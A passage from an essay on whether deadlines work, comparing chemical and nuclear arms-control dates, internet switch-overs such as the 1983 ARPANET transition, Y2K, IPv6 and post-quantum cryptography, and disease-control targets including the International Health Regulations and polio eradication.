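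| Chemical weapons, Russia | April 2007, then April 2012 | Met late, by 10 years and 5 months |
| Chemical weapons, United States | April 2007, then April 2012 | Met late, by 16 years and 2 months |

The American delay is even longer when measured from Congress's first deadline. In the mid-1980s Congress ordered the Army to destroy nearly all of the stockpile by September 1994, and later moved the deadline to 1997, then 1999, then 2004. *U.S. Dilemmas in Meeting the CWC's Destruction Deadline* (1998) judged even 2004 highly unlikely, because costs were rising and people disagreed about how to destroy the weapons.

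The Army wanted to burn the weapons in automated plants at each of the nine storage sites. In February 1984 it explained this at a meeting near the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, which about 300 residents attended, according to an article on Portside. Many of them did not want a nerve gas incinerator near their homes. Craig Williams, who attended, spent the following decades campaigning for neutralisation, which breaks the chemicals down in liquid. In 1996 Congress withheld money for incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado until the Army had tested alternatives. It had also forbidden the Army to move the weapons to other states, so the Army could not take Kentucky's rockets to an incinerator already running elsewhere. The Colorado plant started work in 2015 and the Kentucky plant in 2019.

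Environmental law added more steps. *Dismantling Excess Weapons*, a law review article, called the Army's incineration programme deeply flawed and examined whether the treaty took priority over the federal statute that requires environmental reviews, and whether federal policy could override state and local rules. The Army estimated early on that the whole job would cost under $2 billion. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* put spending since 1986 at more than $41.7 billion, adjusted for inflation.

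Russia fell behind mainly because it lacked money. It missed the 1% milestone in 2000 and did not open its first destruction plant until December 2002, with German help. Other foreign donors, including the United States, helped pay for the later plants.

### Did the missed date still work?

The treaty date can't have started the American programme, which had been destroying weapons since 1990. The Army had its own reasons to get rid of them, since they were obsolete and some were leaking. The evidence for an effect is stronger in Russia, which began destroying its weapons only after it joined the treaty, with donors paying to help it meet a treaty obligation.

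A comparison inside the United States also points to some effect. *Disposal, Destruction and Disarmament* compares the destruction of chemical weapons with the disposal of surplus weapons plutonium. Costs grew almost identically in the two programmes, to a projected $40 billion or so each, but when the article appeared, more than 95% of the chemical weapons had been destroyed and none of the plutonium had been disposed of. The article attributes the difference partly to international oversight, not simply to cost, difficulty or political support in Washington. The chemical programme had an international body counting every tonne and a yearly meeting at which other governments could complain, while the plutonium programme had only an agreement with Russia, which Moscow suspended in 2016. The comparison covers only two programmes, and they differed in other ways.

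Governments also handled the missed date sensibly. In early 2008 an American official proposed that members set up a working group on a possible breach of the 2012 deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). In December 2011 the members decided, with only Iran voting against, that a country running late must submit a detailed plan with its own completion date, report on progress and accept visits. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, describes this as a second five-year extension, but the legal deadline remained 2012, so the late countries were still late, though now with a published schedule. The United States finished twelve weeks before its own target of the end of September 2023. Rozei adds that American officials feared Iran, Syria and Russia would use the delay as evidence of hypocrisy.

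Weapons counts cover only what a government admits to having. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and shipped out the last of its 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014. Neither the United States nor Russia, the two largest possessors, moved nearly as fast. OPCW investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions up to 2018.

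### Disarmament "at an early date"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to have them. Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. It specifies no year, no number of weapons and no body to judge compliance.

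The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986, and has around 12,000 today. Disarmament can be described as more than 80% complete if the count starts in 1986, or as progress that came only after the arms race got much worse if it starts in 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date", allows both descriptions. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. Only three of the cases went ahead, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without considering what "early" means, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

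NPT members tried to be more specific at their review conference in 2000, where they agreed on 13 practical steps. The nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals but again set no target year. Another step called for START II to take effect soon and for the two large powers to preserve the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared START II void the next day.

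One of the 13 steps did have a date. It urged governments to start negotiating a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons immediately and to aim to finish within five years, by 2005. The talks were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block the agenda, and they have never got going. The target lapsed without any decision to drop it, so its outcome differs little from that of the steps without dates.

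The ban on nuclear testing is a more useful contrast, because governments set a deadline for finishing the treaty's text but none for bringing it into force. In 1995 NPT members called for a test ban treaty no later than 1996. India blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, meeting the deadline.

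The treaty cannot take effect, however, until it is ratified by 44 named countries, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Britain, Russia and China wanted to ensure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound too. The rule gave each of the 44 a veto, unlike the Montreal Protocol's majority vote. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Nine ratifications were then missing: those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. If the treaty had not taken effect after three years, its members could hold a conference to speed up ratification, but they could not waive the requirement for any of the 44. They have held conferences about every two years since 1999.

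The test-ban treaty has probably had an effect anyway. It has a working network of monitoring stations, and since it opened for signature only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests, about ten in all, compared with more than 2,000 tests before. But the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had already stopped testing by 1992, so the treaty does little to explain why they stopped. The approaching date mattered more for France and China, which hurried through their last tests in 1995 and 1996.

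### When the limits themselves run out

Expiry dates in arms control have had very different outcomes.

| Agreement | Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles (SALT I) | October 1977 | Lapsed; both sides said they would keep to the limits while they negotiated |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1995 (decision due) | Members made it permanent |
| START I | December 2009 | Lapsed; a replacement took effect 14 months later |
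| New START, first term | February 2021 | Extended for five years, two days before the end |
| UN resolution on the Iran nuclear deal | October 2025 | Overtaken; UN sanctions returned three weeks before |
| New START, second term | February 2026 | Lapsed with no replacement |

Supporters of expiry dates argue that the dates force governments to talk, that negotiators accept strict limits more easily if the limits won't bind their successors forever, and that a new treaty can cover weapons the old one missed. START I supports this view fairly well. The treaty allowed five-year extensions, but Washington and Moscow decided to replace it because it had become cumbersome and expensive. In September 2008 the Russian foreign minister complained that the talks were going nowhere, according to NTI's *START I*. Formal negotiations opened in May 2009, less than seven months before the treaty expired.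 The presidents signed New START the following April, only four months after the expiry, but inspections stopped until the new treaty took effect.

The opposing argument is that an expiry date rewards waiting, because a government that expects to be stronger later, or that dislikes the limits, only has to let time pass. An expiry date hurts those who want to keep the limits, whereas the burial ban in the 1984 American waste law threatened the companies that preferred delay.

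New START's last years fit the second argument better. The treaty allowed only one extension, and Presidents Biden and Putin used it in 2021. The two countries did not agree on a new treaty in the five years that followed, mainly because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the treaty ended, cited a source who said that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

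China also refused to join. At the NPT conference that spring, its disarmament chief said Washington was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in the talks the United States proposed. The United States had a reason to be patient, because without the treaty it could put more warheads on its missiles in response to China's growing arsenal.

In September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen that month on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according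 to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. The last two reports come from Russian state media, and neither mentions a date for negotiations. The lapse may still lead to a new treaty, as the 2009 lapse did, but in 2009 the two sides were already negotiating when the old treaty ended.

### Iran and the clock on sanctions

The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers and the EU in 2015 had several expiry dates. The cap on working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would last ten years. The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep would last fifteen, and monitoring of its uranium mines twenty-five. Critics said Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire. Supporters answered that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits, and that its promise under the NPT not to build a bomb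 had no end date.

Neither side's prediction was properly tested, because President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when all the main limits had at least seven years left. The expiry dates were part of his reason for withdrawing. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

The deal also let any participant complain of a serious breach, after which the old UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. The power to complain would expire on 18 October 2025, along with the UN resolution behind the deal.

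Britain, France and Germany had objected to Iran's breaches for years without using their power to restore UN sanctions. They used it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired and two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They offered to delay the expiry by up to six months if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. They reached no agreement with Iran, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid and declared in October that the UN resolution granting the power had ended on schedule.

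The expiry date clearly pushed three governments to act when they did, after years of hesitation, much as bargainers in laboratory experiments settle in the last moments before a deadline. Iran still did not return to the limits, and the United States and Israel attacked it again on 28 February 2026.

### The treaty that gave up its expiry date

The NPT has never lapsed, because its drafters wrote an unusual expiry clause that kept it from ending by default. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, its members had to meet and decide, by majority, whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, while many developing countries preferred renewable terms that would let them press for disarmament at each renewal.

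In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got a 1996 target date for the test ban, stronger review conferences every five years and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty's expiry date had given those countries their best leverage to win concessions, and they used it up by accepting permanence. China carried out a nuclear test four days after the extension.

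Later promises were weaker. The 2010 review conference called for a meeting in 2012 on the Middle East zone. The organisers postponed it, and it never took place. The 2015 review conference collapsed over the same subject. Failure to agree at a review conference also has no automatic consequence, since the treaty continues as before and members meet again five years later. Only four of the eleven conferences so far, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, have ended with an agreed review of the treaty.

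The most recent Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without agreement. It was the first time three in a row had failed, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the agreement early and revised it four times, cutting it from 13 pages to eight, but decided not to put the last version to the members. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats quoted in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

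Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of deadlock over a single regional issue: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. He concludes that the conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The changes to the draft support this criticism. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a halt in producing bomb material, or the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five powers worked together to remove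 the more specific commitments, although the Americans failed to remove the support for the test ban.

So even if Iran and the United States had compromised, the members would have approved a text that asked for "constructive dialogue" and set no date for reducing any weapon. The next review conference is due in 2031.

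## Switch-over dates on the internet

Everyone on a computer network may want a new system and still have good reason not to move first. This differs from an arms treaty, in which each party has to give something up and worries that the others will cheat.

Suppose 100 offices exchange messages, and each gains one unit of benefit from every other office it can reach. A new system would give two units per office, but it can't communicate with the old one. An office that switches alone goes from 99 units to none. It benefits from switching only if it expects at least 34 others to switch too. A shared date can create that expectation without a fine, because an office that stayed behind would soon have few others to talk to. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right one morning in September 1967, drivers had reason to keep to the date even without a penalty, because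 anyone still on the left would have met oncoming traffic.

A switch-over date has much less effect if offices can run both systems at once. An office that runs both can still reach everyone, but it has no reason to turn the old system off, and offices that haven't switched lose nothing by waiting.

Officials choose most switch-over dates and can postpone them, but a few are fixed by the calendar or by the way a program stores numbers.

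### The ARPANET on 1 January 1983

The ARPANET's original rules for exchanging data, called NCP, could not handle the radio and satellite networks that the US Defense Department was building in the 1970s. Researchers designed a replacement, TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for every organisation on the network to change over. Work had to begin by January 1982, most machines were to be using TCP/IP by July, and the last conversion was due in November.

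Machines could not all switch on the same day, so a few that used both protocols would relay traffic between the rest. Postel measured the burden on these relays by multiplying the number of machines that used only NCP by the number that used only TCP/IP. By his estimates, which he admitted were speculative, the product would rise from 356 in January 1982 to 3,825 in September, then fall to zero at the deadline. Stopping with the 200 machines evenly split between the two protocols would have produced 10,000, the heaviest possible burden by this measure.

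The deadline for switching from NCP to TCP/IP came late in a long programme. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, recalled in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (2009) that he spent almost five years getting people to write versions for as many operating systems as possible, and pushed for a compulsory change only once those existed. The network's managers could also block NCP traffic centrally, and did so twice during 1982 to demonstrate this.

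The researcher David Smallberg tested every listed machine each week to see whether it would accept a TCP/IP connection. *Summary of Smallberg surveys* (Westine, Smallberg and Postel, 1983) collects the results.

| Survey date | Machines tested | Accepted remote login | Accepted mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | 315 | 83 (26%) | 63 (20%) |
| 28 December 1982 | 314 | 95 (30%) | 72 (23%) |
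| 4 January 1983 | 315 | 151 (48%) | 124 (39%) |
| 18 January 1983 | 323 | 172 (53%) | 154 (48%) |
| 22 February 1983 | 325 | 190 (58%) | 178 (55%) |

The figures can't reach 100%, because some machines did not offer these services. Westine and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 89%, so about two-thirds of the machines that could have changed had done so by late February. Some of the rest were probably just switched off. Smallberg's survey of 1 February, *Who talks TCP?* (1983), found that 161 of the 214 machines listed as offering remote login over TCP/IP accepted a connection, and 29 others were dead.

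The jump at the deadline is the best evidence that the date mattered. In the first week of January, 56 more machines began accepting logins, compared with 12 in the previous three weeks. Many of them must have had the software ready and waited until the last moment to turn it on, so the date probably influenced when people switched more than whether they prepared.

Andrew Malis, who wrote the code that blocked NCP, spent New Year's Day 1983 turning off NCP for every machine not on an approved list of exceptions. Site managers who had ignored the warnings telephoned to complain. Malis (2023) recalled in *Memories of Flag Day?* that the list grew for a few days and then shrank, and that very few NCP-only machines remained by the end of the year. He thought NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement. In *Question*, Alex McKenzie (2020), another veteran of the network, wrote that the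 conversion ended in June 1983, about five months late.

The exceptions kept the slippage from doing much harm. Late sites could get temporary permission, but they had to ask, and the managers knew exactly which sites were late. Few later switch-overs have had such favourable conditions. The network had only about 300 machines, and one government department paid for it and could disconnect anyone.

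### The year 2000

In the early decades of computing, programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so a program might read 00 as 1900. The Australian Treasury noted that the timing of the problem was "known precisely", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. No official could grant an extension. An uncorrected program would go wrong whether or not a regulator noticed, so p in the earlier comparison was close to 1, but F was a guess because nobody knew how much damage the failure would do.

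Estimates of what the world spent on Y2K fixes vary widely. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put the total at $200 billion, half of it in the United States (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists other worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight, but none caused serious disruption.

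The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. The economist John Quiggin, who had publicly predicted a non-event, disagreed. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argued that most of the money was wasted, noting that Italy did little and Eastern Europe almost nothing, yet both came through unharmed. Consultants had expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems where failure was intolerable and fixed the others when they broke. In his account, managers overspent because anyone who argued for waiting would get little credit if right and all the blame if wrong.

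Engineers answer that they found serious faults. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a Swedish nuclear plant whose reactor shut down when operators set its clocks forward in 1998. They missed other faults. A hospital computer system in England miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Thomas had led Deloitte's year 2000 consulting business, so he was defending his own work, much as Quiggin was defending his forecast.

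The countries that spent little are the closest thing to a control group, but they spent more than people who make this argument suggest. Thomas reproduces estimates for 1999 of $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. These figures leave out the earlier years, when Americans did much of their work and other countries did very little, so the full gap was wider. Late starters also paid less for the same repair. Checking a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996. People expected the price to rise above $4 as programmers became scarce, but better automated tools cut it to a few cents.

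Quiggin replied that Australia should then have waited too. That would have been good advice for one country, but not all could wait, because somebody had to pay for the tools. The repairs to banks, power stations and hospitals were probably worth making, and the checks on fax machines and small firms' computers probably were not. The US government's final report acknowledged that most small businesses had managed by fixing faults as they appeared. Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that neither side had changed its position much.

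Because the year 2000 deadline could not be moved, the work was finished on time, which is unusual for large computer projects, but some of it was poor. Many firms that replaced their systems ran out of time for testing. An Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a state rescue. Other organisations turned their clocks back or set programs to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which only postponed the problem.

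### A larger address system

The 1983 protocols gave the internet about 4 billion addresses (Internet Society, 2016). By the early 1990s engineers could see that the addresses would run out, and in 1995 they published a successor, IPv6, with a practically unlimited supply. A machine that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only the older IPv4, so the internet faced the same problem as the ARPANET, but with millions of networks and no one able to disconnect them.

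The US government tried to lead by setting dates for its own agencies.

| Order issued | Due | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | June 2008 | Make their main networks able to carry IPv6 |
| 2010 | September 2012 | Offer public websites and other outside services over IPv6 |
| 2010 | September 2014 | Upgrade the internal computers that connect to the internet |
| 2020 | September 2023 | Run 20% of networked equipment on IPv6 alone |
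| 2020 | September 2024 | Raise that share to 50% |
| 2020 | September 2025 | Raise it to 80% |

Agencies largely met the 2008 date by sending test traffic across their networks, and many then went back to using IPv4 for everything. On the 2012 date, only about a fifth of the federal domains that government monitors tested had working IPv6 websites. Both orders let agencies run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side, which costs more than running one and brings little benefit until others have moved to IPv6. The 2020 order was better designed because it counts only machines that use IPv6 alone towards the target.

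Private companies made better use of a date. Large websites were afraid to turn on IPv6 because a small fraction of visitors had faulty connections, and a site that went first would look broken to them and lose them to a competitor. So Google, Facebook, Yahoo and others switched it on together for 24 hours on 8 June 2011. Little went wrong, and on 6 June 2012 they turned it on for good. No one faced a penalty for staying out. The shared date removed the disadvantage of going first, as in the example of the 100 offices.

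At the time of the 2012 launch, under 1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, and the share is now around half. The growth came especially from mobile phone companies that needed addresses for millions of new customers and could not get enough IPv4 addresses cheaply. Other companies have put off the change by sharing one address among many customers or buying spare addresses. IPv4 still has no end date, thirty-one years after engineers published IPv6.

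### Signed domain names

The domain name system translates a website's name into a numerical address. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a flaw that let attackers plant false answers and send visitors to an impostor's site. A known remedy was to attach a digital signature to each answer, but hardly anybody used it, because signing names was of little use until others checked the signatures, and there were few signatures to check.

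That August the White House budget office ordered the operators of .gov to sign the top of the domain by January 2009 and agencies to sign their own names by December 2009. The operators finished in early 2009, but outside tests found that only about 20% of agencies had signed their names shortly after the December deadline, and about half had done so a year later.

Many agencies missed the deadline, but it probably still had a large effect. Fewer than one in ten .com names are signed even now, and their owners never had a deadline. Government names may have been easier to sign than the average business's, since agencies have technical staff, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The budget office could not disconnect a late agency, but anyone could identify one in seconds with a public test, and reporters published the results.

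### Handing over the internet's master lists

Since 1998 ICANN, a Californian non-profit, has kept the master lists of top-level domains and blocks of internet addresses so that two networks don't claim the same one. It did this at first under contract to the US Commerce Department. The government said in 1998 that it meant to end its oversight by 30 September 2000 at the latest, but it then renewed the arrangement for more than a decade.

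In March 2014 the department announced that it was ready to give up its role, and pointed to the expiry of its contract on 30 September 2015 as the natural time to do so. Internet companies, engineers, users and governments first had to agree on a replacement plan with broad support. The plan had to keep the naming system secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that relied on the lists, and preserve an open internet. The department would reject any plan that gave its role to a government or an intergovernmental body.

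The groups writing the plan could not finish in time, largely because they wanted stronger control over ICANN first. They asked who could stop its board from misusing its position without the American government behind them. They settled on powers to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. In 2015 the department asked the groups how long they needed, then extended the contract by a year. The groups delivered the plan in March 2016, and the department found in June that it met the conditions.

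The delay was harmless because ICANN kept maintaining the lists under the old contract while the talks went on. The new date came from the people who had to do the work, and the conditions stayed the same, so everyone could tell how much work remained. American oversight would also end automatically if the contract ran out, so opponents had to act to prevent that. Senator Ted Cruz tried to block the transfer in a spending bill and failed. Four states sued, and on the final day a federal judge in Texas refused to halt the transfer. It took effect on 1 October 2016, a year after the 2015 date and sixteen years after the original one.

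### The World Summit's goals for 2015

Governments set much vaguer targets at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Geneva plan listed ten targets for 2015, including connecting villages, schools, libraries and hospitals, and putting information and communication technology "within reach" of more than half the world's people.

The Geneva plan gave no country a quota, and for years its targets had no agreed measures. A group of international agencies published a full set of indicators only in 2011, eight years into the twelve-year plan. By 2015 about 43% of people used the internet. The plan missed its target if "within reach" means being online, but it can also be called a success because most of the world's population already lived in range of a mobile phone signal. More than half of people were online by about 2018. Falling prices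 for phones and data could account for all of this growth, and it is hard to find a government that built a network because of the plan.

The review in December 2015 set no comparable list of targets and scheduled another review for 2025. At the 2025 review, in New York, governments adopted a text by consensus and made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body. The forum is a yearly discussion meeting, and its mandate had previously needed periodic renewal. By then about 6 billion people, nearly three-quarters of the world's population, were online. The reviews took place on schedule and kept officials talking, but a deadline for producing a document can do little more than that.

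### Encryption before quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody knows when one will exist, but governments have had to set dates for replacing that encryption anyway. Waiting until one exists would be too late for some secrets, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decode them later.

The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, after an eight-year public competition.

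| Who set it | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency | January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems supports the new methods |
| NIST (2024 draft) | 2030 | The most common key sizes of the old methods are discouraged |
| White House (2022) and NIST's draft | 2035 | Agencies have moved as far as feasible, and the old methods are disallowed |
| EU member states (2025 roadmap) | End of 2026 | Every country has begun the change |
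| EU member states | End of 2030 | High-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, are protected |
| EU member states | End of 2035 | Medium-risk uses are protected as far as feasible |

The European dates are recommendations, and the first is only weeks away. The request that countries start by 2026 is much like Postel's demand that everybody begin work a year before the ARPANET changed over, but nobody can disconnect a country that has not begun.

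Some companies have chosen earlier dates as estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption have fallen. In 2019 researchers thought that breaking a widely used type of key would take about 20 million quantum bits, the computer's basic units, and in 2025 one of them cut the figure to under a million. In March 2026 Google set 2029 as the date for its own migration, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, chose the same year soon afterwards.

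Part of the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography has gone quickly without any government deadline. A browser and a website can agree on a quantum-resistant key if both support it and fall back on the old method if they don't, so neither side loses anything by moving first. Google, Apple and a few other firms control most browsers, and after they turned the feature on, its share of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handles grew to more than half by late 2025. Digital signatures, which prove that a website is genuine, have barely begun to change. The new ones are many times larger, and certificate issuers, browser makers and website owners all have to support them before anyone benefits.

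## Dates without the means to meet them: biosecurity and disease control

The companies that turned on IPv6 together in 2012 already had the equipment and engineers to do it. Governments also agree on shared dates for controlling disease, but their means differ enormously. A rich country may already meet most of the requirements, while a poor one would have to build laboratories and train people to run them. Governments usually report their own progress, and one that falls behind can ask for more time without penalty.

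A fine would not help a government that can't afford a laboratory. A government that can afford one gets only part of the benefit, because catching an outbreak early also protects its neighbours. *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) reports that a commission set up after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 estimated that preparing the world properly would cost an extra $4.5 billion a year, or 65 cents per person. The commission put the expected losses from pandemics at $60 billion a year. The spending looks like a bargain for the world as a whole, but no government had agreed to pay for it.

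### The health regulations and their extensions

The International Health Regulations are a treaty on outbreaks that binds 196 states. The current version, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, took effect on 15 June 2007. It requires every state to have "core capacities" for detecting and responding to outbreaks, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. States had two years to assess their capacities and make a plan, then three more to fill the gaps, according to *Biosafety and biosecurity as essential pillars of international health security*. A state could get two more years by submitting a plan, and another two in exceptional circumstances.

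| Due | What states reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | About a fifth said they had the capacities | Replaced with 2014 for more than 100 states |
| June 2014 | 64 of 193 (33%) said they had them, 81 asked for more time and 48 did not reply | Replaced with 2016 for all 81 |
| June 2016 | Many still fell short, and the treaty allowed no third extension | Dropped, with no new legal date |

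WHO, the UN's health agency, gave a second extension to every state that asked, which suggests that it did not apply the "exceptional circumstances" test strictly. The 48 states that did not reply faced no penalty either. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* lists the usual explanations for the shortfall, including weak health services, competing priorities, little foreign help and weak oversight. Of these, a stricter deadline would address only weak oversight.

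Even the 33% figure was probably too high, because governments assessed themselves. Ebola exposed the weakness when it spread in Guinea for about three months before a laboratory identified it in March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, almost all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

In February 2016 WHO introduced an outside evaluation, in which foreign and local experts review a country's own figures, visit the country, and publish a colour-coded result. More than 100 countries volunteered over the next few years. The experts generally gave lower scores than governments had given themselves. Countries could still decline a visit, which Gostin and colleagues considered a major weakness.

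Governments also still score themselves each year. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score in WHO's Western Pacific region rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. Nine states' scores changed by at least 10 percentage points in those three years. Some states may have lost staff after the pandemic, but laboratories and surveillance systems seldom change that fast, so part of the change in scores probably comes from how officials filled in the form.

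### Did the scores predict anything?

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether the things governments had promised to build by 2012 were the right ones. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by two American organisations and the Economist's research arm, placed the United States first and Britain second for preparedness. Both later had higher death rates than most other rich countries.

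The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found no clear link between preparedness scores, including those from outside evaluations, and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths instead of reported ones and adjusted for the age of each population. They found that countries with higher scores on the 2019 index had fewer deaths, although the United States remained an exception. Some of Ledesma's team worked for NTI, one of the organisations behind the index.

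The second method is better in one important way, since poor countries failed to count many of their COVID deaths and have younger populations. But the scores mostly recorded whether a country had laboratories, plans and staff, and could not show whether its leaders would use them, so a government could have fully met the 2012 deadline and still responded badly in 2020.

### The Global Health Security Agenda

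In February 2014, after most states had missed the first date, the United States and more than two dozen other countries started the Global Health Security Agenda. It had numerical targets, peer reviews and funding. The United States promised to help at least 30 countries meet the targets within five years and spent about $1 billion, mostly in 17 of them.

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined those 17 countries near the end of the period. Most had some capacity in each of 11 areas, such as laboratories and disease reporting, but problems remained. The 2019 goal was therefore missed, though the funding probably built more capacity than the treaty's deadline had. The partnership replaced that goal with a 2024 goal for more than 100 countries to improve to a defined level in at least five areas.

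Progress towards the 2024 goal is hard to judge because a country needs two outside evaluations to demonstrate an improvement, and most had completed only one by the end of 2024. The partners had already decided to continue until 2028, so they replaced this date with a later one too.

### Smallpox and polio

Eradication has a much clearer test of success, because the disease either still circulates or it doesn't. Two programmes run largely by the same organisation had very different results.

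WHO's member states first voted to eradicate smallpox in 1959 but provided little money, and the disease remained common in Africa and South Asia. In 1966 they approved an intensified programme with its own budget of about $2.4 million a year, and gave it ten years from January 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, ten months after the target date.

In 1988 they resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. It was then paralysing about 350,000 children a year.

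| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Infections with visible signs | Nearly all, as a rash | About 1 in 200 causes paralysis |
| Vaccine | One dose, stable in heat | Several doses, which need cold storage |
| Can the vaccine virus cause outbreaks? | No | Yes, where few children are immune |
| Cost | About $300 million | More than $20 billion |
| Outcome | Met late, by ten months | Replaced with later dates, still unmet |

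These differences reinforced one another. Smallpox searchers could go from house to house with a picture of the rash, find almost every patient and vaccinate the people nearby. By the time polio paralyses one child, the virus may have infected hundreds of others without causing symptoms. Other illnesses also cause paralysis, so a laboratory has to test each suspected case. Polio vaccinators also have to visit every child several times, which gives armed groups more chances to interfere. In Pakistan and Afghanistan, militants have banned vaccination teams or killed their members.

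| Target for stopping wild polio | Wild cases that year |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 719 |
| 2002 | 1,918 |
| 2012 | 223 |
| 2014 | 359 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2025 | 52 |

The last target follows from a timetable that the programme's partners announced in October 2024. They aimed to certify the world free of wild polio by the end of 2027, and certifiers want at least two years without the virus first. The partners postponed to 2029 the certification that outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio have ended. In recent years those outbreaks have paralysed more children than wild polio has.

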